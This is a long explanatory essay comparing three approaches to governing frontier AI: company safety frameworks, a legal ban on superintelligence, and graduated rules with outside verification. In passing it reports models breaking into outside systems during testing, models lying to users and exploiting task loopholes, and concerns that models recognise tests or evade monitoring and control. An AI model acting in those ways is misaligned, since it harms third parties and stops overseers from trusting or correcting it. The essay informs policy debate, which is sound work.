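# Trust, prohibition or verified graduated rules: three approaches to governing advanced AI

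## Three ways to govern advanced AI, and the terms needed to compare them

Advanced AI governance is the set of laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements that shape how people build and use the most capable AI systems. The field is young and its boundaries are unclear. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* ranges from safety practices inside a single laboratory to licensing, pauses on development and multilateral treaties. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the superintelligence that may follow them, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

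Governments and companies can respond to the dangers of such systems in three main ways. Under developer self-governance, the companies that build the models set, apply and judge their own safety rules. Prohibition is a legal ban on building certain systems, permanently or until stated conditions are met. A graduated verified regime imposes duties that grow with a model's risk and lets outsiders check whether developers meet them.

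### How a model comes into being

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. An algorithm shifts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with curated examples, human ratings and rewards for correct answers. Finally, engineers add the surrounding software (a chat window, web access, filters for harmful requests) and deploy the system. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

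"Put to use" can mean that a company deploys a model internally, for its own staff and research, or that it releases the model to customers or the public. Some developers release the weights for anyone to download, and after that they have no practical way to recall the copies.

Developers do not write a model's behaviour by hand, so they have to test the model to find out what they have built. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, a common form of evaluation, testers search for inputs that cause unwanted behaviour.

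Alignment is the match between what a model does and what people intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but was not the one the researchers intended. That error was harmless, but with much more capable systems the worry is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

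### Where a rule can act

The earliest point is before training starts, when rules are usually based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. (FLOP/s is a rate. A cluster that sustains 10^19 FLOP/s performs 10^25 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.) The European Union's AI Act places obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That figure is a threshold, a measured level of computation, capability or risk at which a duty or a ban begins. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons for choosing computation. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so others can detect them. Export controls and licences can prevent some buyers from getting advanced chips. Operations can also be counted, which is hard to do with ideas or algorithms.

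A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, whereas a capability threshold can't be applied until there is a model to test. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and a threshold based on pre-training compute alone would miss much of those gains.

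*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the United States Congress that would intervene at later points. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into building frontier models. Government evaluators would also test models before internal deployment and again before release. The MONITOR Act focuses on release, for which developers would need a licence. The SAFE draft would also apply after release, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

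Of these points, internal use is probably the easiest to overlook. A company can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, and a rule that begins at release does not cover this. Lorica (2026) is generally wary of new regulation. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, however, he argues that requiring that a model be evaluated before it helps build the next one is more practical, at least in principle, than banning self-improving AI. He still asks who would set the criteria.

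### What a rule forbids, and whose word counts

Two questions separate the three approaches: what is forbidden, and on whose word does compliance rest?

Under developer self-governance, the law has no prohibitions specific to frontier models. Each company sets its own limits, usually in a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Compliance depends on the developer's word. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes industry self-regulation similarly, with participants setting the standards and enforcement depending on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. The White House Accord of September 2026 fits this approach because it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight, as Wheeler points out in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026).

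Prohibition clearly specifies what is forbidden. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A law or treaty imposing such a ban would also have to specify who checks compliance, which a public statement can leave open.

In a graduated verified regime, what is forbidden depends on the model. A small model might carry no duties. Above one threshold, the developer might have to report and test; above a higher one, it might have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Compliance rests on verification, which means gathering evidence that a party keeps a rule without having to take its word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) supplies the underlying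 idea of a verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement that people can support or challenge with evidence and argument. For example, "We trained this model with fewer than 10^25 operations" is a verifiable claim if somebody can get access to the records, while "We take safety seriously" is not. Brundage and colleagues compare air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technical norms around it, much more than because of the manufacturer's publicity.

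Real proposals mix these approaches, and bans do so most visibly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an international agreement that would halt dangerous AI advances while keeping today's safe applications available. Verification is a key part of it because the parties would not trust one another. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* opposes a halt, arguing that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. Both sides agree that a ban is worth little without verification, but they disagree about whether verification is feasible and tolerable. A ban also needs a boundary that an inspector can apply. Lorica, for example, asks whether a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software is already engaged in self-improving AI.

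Some proposals also combine prohibition with graduated rules. According to AI Central's *A Look At The Facts*, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new agency had safety standards and a review process in place. The pause could therefore lead to a graduated regime. The SAFE AI Act is graduated in form, but Hashim and colleagues note that its power to demand meaningful human oversight would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would add a prohibited top tier to the Act's graduated rules.

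Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, passing the body's tests could later become a condition of entering the American market. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a similar progression from supervision by contract to supervision by statute, arguing that a contract binds only those who sign it, and binds them least when they have the most to lose from stopping.

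The division into three is therefore an aid to comparison, and other writers divide the field differently. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) uses a fairly similar division, but it places licensing, compulsory transparency and international oversight bodies between prohibition and alignment research, rather than between prohibition and trust in developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes four trajectories in the *Summary* of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It favours an international "off switch" followed by a halt. Its light-touch trajectory is close to developer self-governance. The other two are an American national project to reach superintelligence first, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. These two are strategies for rivalry between states and don't fit neatly under the three headings, although a national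 project would still have to decide what its own engineers may build and who checks them.

### A small game

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates why checking matters so much. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B careful | B fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains 1 by going fast, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B goes fast. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

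Now suppose a rule requires care, inspectors catch a fast developer with probability p, and a developer they catch faces a penalty F. Going fast still gains 1, but the expected penalty is p × F, so care is the better choice only when p × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 5, the chance of detection has to be above 20%.

Developer self-governance adds no legal penalty, so F is whatever penalty customers, staff and the public can impose. Its defenders can fairly reply that the payoffs in the table may be wrong. If being careful earns a company more than 1 in extra trust, the problem goes away. They can also point out that companies face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each developer stays careful until the other goes fast, after which both go fast permanently. Let d be the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Staying careful is then worth 3/(1 − d) and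 going fast first is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d), so staying careful is worth more whenever d is above one half. But this only works if each developer can see what the other did.

Prohibition legally removes the fast option for the systems it covers, but in practice it works through a large penalty, F. The Sanders bill provides for up to twenty years in prison. If F were 50, a detection probability, p, just above 2% would be enough to deter violations. If p is zero, because the project is secret or outside the law's reach, no penalty is large enough.

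A graduated verified regime mainly raises p, the chance of detection, through inspections, records of chip use and embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's). It can also respond when the stakes change. If more powerful models raise the gain from going fast from 1 to 3 while F stays at 5, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 60%, which is one argument for duties that tighten as models improve. But mutual care is worth only 1 more to each developer than mutual haste, so checks that reduce each developer's payoff by more than 1 would outweigh the benefit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives a condition of the same kind for two rival states.

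The table omits the risk of disaster. Suppose that fast development, by one party or both, has a probability q of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A fast developer facing a careful one then expects 4(1 − q), which is less than 3 once q exceeds 25%. Above that threshold, each party does best to be careful if the other is careful, even without inspections. But if the other is fast, each still does better by being fast, because 2(1 − q) is greater than 1 − q. The parties could therefore settle into both being careful or both being fast.

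Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a much fuller model, where two firms choose their speed continuously and the risk depends on how far capabilities have outrun safety. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone). At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it) are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. The original table is the low-risk case, so anyone who thinks the danger is grave should expect somewhat more voluntary restraint than it predicts. The model also gives a reason for outside checks, because pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time. A firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

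### From principles to bills

By 2020 many developers had adopted ethics principles. Brundage and colleagues objected that year that such principles were non-binding and that outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed them. They proposed outside audits, audit trails and precise measurement of computing power. The debate became public in March 2023, when an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would treat as intolerable. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was still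 voluntary. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during testing, and some of the targets never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. TechCentral reported that by July the heads of the leading laboratories broadly agreed that Washington should regulate them and differed mainly over who should hold the authority. In September more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. By early December Congress had the three bills before it, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

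## The case for relying on developers' own rules

The companies accepted the 31 December deadline under a voluntary agreement with the White House, and no law requires them to meet it. President Trump presents that as a strength. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters on the day of the signing, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. His administration is the most powerful supporter of developer self-governance, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has publicly backed the agreement. Anthropic published the first safety framework but asks for binding law, so some of the best evidence for self-governance comes from a company that considers it insufficient.

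### Knowledge, speed and the risk of legislating too early

Before any outsider can try a model, its developers know how the training run went, which tests the model failed and what it does when employees use it. People who write rules for testing need that knowledge, and even those who have it get the rules wrong.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of changes since the first version of September 2023. That version required staff to run a full set of evaluations every three months. A year later the company extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and dangerous ones, because the science of evaluation was not precise enough to support that figure. Finally, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and keep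 running unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it decided that the ability, at the level first envisaged, did not require them. If Congress had copied the 2023 text into a statute, developers would have had to follow all three rules until Congress amended the statute.

Companies can repair such mistakes quickly. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and revised it four more times by 8 July, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. The first revision, 37 days after the rewrite, fixed an ambiguity that readers had spotted, according to the company's page of past versions (Anthropic, 2026). The February text referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which could have meant either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning.

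But a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can correct one, and the February rewrite also dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause. The argument from speed is strong against a statute that prescribes particular tests, but much weaker against one that requires developers to publish and follow a framework and lets them or a regulator set the tests.

This may be why many supporters of self-governance want law to come later rather than not at all. The White House agreement itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. On this view, companies experiment, the better practices spread, and legislators write down what has worked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and finds that these frameworks then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE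 Act and the EU AI Act. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the agreement balances regulation with room for innovation, which he said includes work on making models safer.

### Reputation, liability and China

Supporters also think that careless developers already lose out in the market, because customers won't hand their work to a system they distrust. This gives developers a commercial reason to invest in controls. The agreement's opening makes every company responsible for developing its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg called the agreement "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that each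 laboratory's technology will work as intended.

The law can reinforce this even without AI-specific rules. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and American securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in its prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November to state that it had met one of its own safety thresholds. If that statement had been false, investors could have sued, whereas the same claim in a voluntary safety report would mostly have put the company's reputation at risk.

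These penalties work best when the people harmed are customers or shareholders and the damage is smaller than the company's worth. But Anthropic's framework covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A pandemic on that scale costs the world far more than Anthropic's market value, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put at around $1.3 trillion. No court could collect the difference, so liability alone would leave a developer underinsured against the worst outcomes.

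The administration's other main argument concerns China. In the White House's AI policy plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), Trump calls it a national security imperative for the United States to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The argument is roughly that American law binds only developers within American reach, so if it slows them, Chinese developers will keep going and take the lead. The United States would then face the same dangerous technology with less influence over how people build and use it.

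Anthropic makes a similar argument about companies. It says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Both arguments concern restraint by only one side, so they leave open whether a limit on every serious competitor would be a good idea. They also pose a problem for self-governance, because a company that slows down voluntarily loses as much ground as one that slows down under a statute. Supporters can reply that a company can drop its own rule as soon as a rival pulls ahead, whereas Congress would take much longer to repeal a law. This flexibility is an advantage if the main danger is losing the race, but if the main danger is the race itself, it lets companies drop the rule when it is most needed.

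### How a safety framework works

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, starts from four capability thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third covers AI systems with enough access and ability to sabotage high-stakes work, including the training of their successors. The fourth covers automated research, especially research on AI itself.

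Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is a plausible main cause and the trend points to still more acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computation each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two, so double the rate would be an 81-fold increase in one year. This is a much higher bar than making researchers twice as productive, since twice the input need not give twice the progress.

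Anthropic no longer fixes its tests in advance, saying that the most accurate ones change too often. Staff instead assemble capability evaluations, evidence about the model's behaviour and an account of the safeguards, and use these to argue how much risk remains.

The safeguards depend on the threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, they include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), controls on who may bypass those classifiers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for sabotage or security threats. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls that each future level would require. The company now considers such lists too rigid and asks instead for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It separates what it will do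 alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the decision.

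Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages removed. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The company must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the cuts would prevent an independent researcher from judging the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish disagreements. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

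Anthropic also assesses itself against safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was fairly specific and had a public deadline, but Anthropic set the test and judged the result itself.

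A harder case arose in November. In the prospectus amendment that Zinner describes, Anthropic judged that it had met the research threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had stated in the technical report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but in version 3.4 the duty to seek outside review applies to a model that crosses the threshold, so it matters whether the company is judging one model or the trend across its models.

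The other two leading frameworks have the same basic structure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and as Critical if it could open new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, management decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff review a safety case before an external launch and, for the AI research levels, before large-scale internal use as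 well.

### A framework in use: GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its framework at the Critical level without waiting for proof that a model had reached it. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), also describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which the company restarted on 28 August.

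On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited number of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

For a supporter of self-governance, this is close to how the system should work. Uncertainty was enough to trigger precautions, the company bore the cost, and it separated the dangerous capability from the rest of the product, which most customers could still use. All this took 27 days. An agency would have needed legal authority over an unreleased system and staff who could test it.

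A sceptic can accept those facts and still object that OpenAI made the decisions itself. It wrote the definition of Critical, ran the process that applied it, judged the new safeguards sufficient and set the release date, all while competing for the customers who were waiting for the model. The case shows that a framework can change what a company does. But because OpenAI also decided what would count as safe enough, the case is much weaker evidence of whether the framework would have stopped a release that OpenAI badly wanted.

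### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is meant to give the companies a common structure. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. On 3 December, as CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement, officials and the companies gave these layers dates that are all still in the future.

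| Layer | What the companies promise | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
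| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and oversee repairs | Meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies "committed" to having minimum standards but used softer wording for the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet in time. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the part of the White House statement on technical controls. The companies are due to produce a roadmap and timeline for these controls by the end of December, so the controls themselves may come later.

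The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that misses a date faces no penalty under it. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Federal review of models before release is also voluntary under an order Trump signed in June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

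Even so, the Accord adds to the six separate frameworks by holding all six companies to the same four commitments and the same deadlines. A reporter can ask each of them in January who its auditor is. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

### What would have to be true for this to work

Common standards matter because a promise to make "a strong argument" means little until people agree on what counts as one. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The minimum standards due in January come closest to fixing this, but the Accord leaves their content to the companies.

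People also have to be able to see when a company breaks its rules, as in the repeated game described earlier. Companies have begun to disclose more. In September OpenAI promised regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models and described six cases, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic disclosed that its systems screened more than a billion actions by its internal AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. These figures are useful, but the companies chose what to count and counted it themselves.

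Breaking a rule must then have consequences for the developer, and the record of earlier pledges is discouraging on this point. In 2023 companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked sixteen signatories whether they would stick to them, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* found that only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment does not break a pledge, and companies had made progress on some of the promises, such as red-teaming. But the responses suggest that a company risks little by letting a pledge lapse once the government that asked for it has left office.

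Competition must also be mild enough for a careful company to survive. Anthropic offered some evidence of this on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the early training of its next model and a 14-day wait before the company uses newly trained AI for research on future models. No law required these delays, which he described as costly. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, while smaller-scale research continued. This suggests that a leading developer can withstand a six-week delay, but Amodei argued that only law can secure widespread compliance.

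Competition makes restraint harder, and Anthropic's promises reflect this. If it has a clear lead with a model past the research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its serious rivals can show strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay if it has to. In a close race against a careless rival, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a delay. These are sensible strategies for a company that can't control its rivals, but they don't commit it to delaying when the race is most dangerous.

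An agreement between the companies could close the gap, but competition law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, but if six rivals agree to hold back their models for six months, a court may treat this as an agreement to restrict supply. Good motives are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors cannot justify a restraint under the Act by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

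Agreements on common safety tests are legally safer, since courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its effect on competition. In 2004 Congress gave standards bodies some extra protection, but did not extend it to the companies that take part in them. Agreements on the pace of development are much riskier, and a president's signature does not exempt anyone from antitrust law. Congress would probably have to pass an exemption before companies could confidently coordinate a slowdown, so even the voluntary approach may need legislation.

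### Failures that critics predict

The most common prediction is that developers will loosen their rules when the rules begin to constrain them. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, "the central principle is trust". GovAI answers that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments on paper that a company won't follow in practice. If Zvi is right, requirements should tend to loosen shortly before a model would have breached them, but if the changes are honest corrections, some should make the rules stricter when that is inconvenient for the company.

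Peter Wildeford has suggested a more specific test, according to Zvi. Anthropic publishes the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs. If Anthropic does not meet them itself, at least while it is ahead, Wildeford would take that as a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

Other critics doubt that the companies' interests match the public's. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the consequences of hacking incidents like those of 2026 will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, blames a race whose harms fall on the public, and expects only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race to reduce them. If he is right, voluntary delays should shrink or disappear when rivals refuse to match them. Anthropic's current delay will be an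 early test, since Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January.

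## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Supporters of a ban think a delay of a few weeks, however sincere, does not address the main problem, because the company then resumes work on something that nobody should build yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the best-known version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, organised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, makes a related case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

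Proposals to prohibit superintelligence differ in their details but share an argument. Developers are trying to build superintelligence, nobody knows how to control it, and nobody could undo a failure. Competition keeps developers from stopping by themselves, so governments should forbid everyone to build it.

### From the danger to a ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that many AI companies openly want to build systems that surpass people at every cognitive task. President Trump has started to treat superintelligence as a prize, saying in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who doubt that superintelligence is near may see no need for a ban, and supporters can answer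 that forbidding something nobody can build places little burden on anyone. That is true of a law that covers only superintelligence itself, but limits on computation would constrain developers from the first day.

The claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence starts from the fact that engineers cannot give a model a chosen goal by adjusting its weights by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had children. It left people with a taste for sweetness and a desire for sex, which served reproduction well until people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A superintelligence, they argue, would also have goals that merely fitted its training, and far more power to pursue them in ways its designers never intended.

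Scher and colleagues add evidence from current models. Users can still word requests in ways that get past a model's safeguards. Models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although developers try to prevent it. Developers' failure to solve these problems is a bad sign, because controlling a superintelligence would be much harder.

It is good evidence that current training methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that developers won't find better ones in time. Some companies hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but still call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also need good reason to trust the systems, or a way to get useful work out of ones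 they don't trust.

Engineers usually learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence rules this out, because developers can practise only on systems too weak to take control, and the first system strong enough to do so has to be safe. They compare that system to a space probe, which engineers can't reach to repair after launch. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think humanity would probably survive AI-enabled wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but might not survive a permanent loss of control. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

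A lot depends on how abruptly AI systems become able to take control. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may see small failures before large ones and learn from them. The break-ins of summer 2026 are consistent with this, since they gave a warning without causing a catastrophe. But a warning helps only if somebody sees it and has time to act, and some of the targets never noticed the break-ins.

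Competition makes it harder to act on a warning. Scher and colleagues describe companies that fear catastrophe but race anyway. They cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. Sanders and his House ally Greg Casar accuse AI companies of breaking their promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August. Still, the companies' pauses have lasted weeks, and supporters of a ban want a halt of years or decades.

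Countries face the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues reject strict licensing, which the argument so far would also support, because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either. An inspector can check an aircraft's brakes because engineers know what makes brakes good, but no one has equivalent knowledge about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, since afterwards governments would have to control every computer that could run it. They don't expect defensive technology to provide enough protection instead, because some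 attacks, possibly including biological ones, may stay much cheaper than the defences against them.

A defender of licensing can reply that an agency could refuse every application until the science improves, which would amount to a ban. But a ban would remain in place until lawmakers changed the law, whereas under licensing each application would give a company another chance to persuade or pressure officials.

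### A permanent ban: the Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September. Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

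Sanders and Casar's bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. Their press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

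The bill combines this permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through further training) a covered system, or deploy one that hadn't already been released. On that description, a developer could not retrain a covered model to fix a safety flaw during the pause unless the law made an exception.

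After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The prison terms of up to twenty years would apply to people who recklessly breach certain provisions, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

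In law, a "permanent" ban has no expiry date and no condition that would end it, though a later Congress could still repeal it. Permanence makes more sense if the worry is broader than loss of control. Casar warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans" as well as of rogue AI, and proof that a system obeys its owner would not address the first danger.

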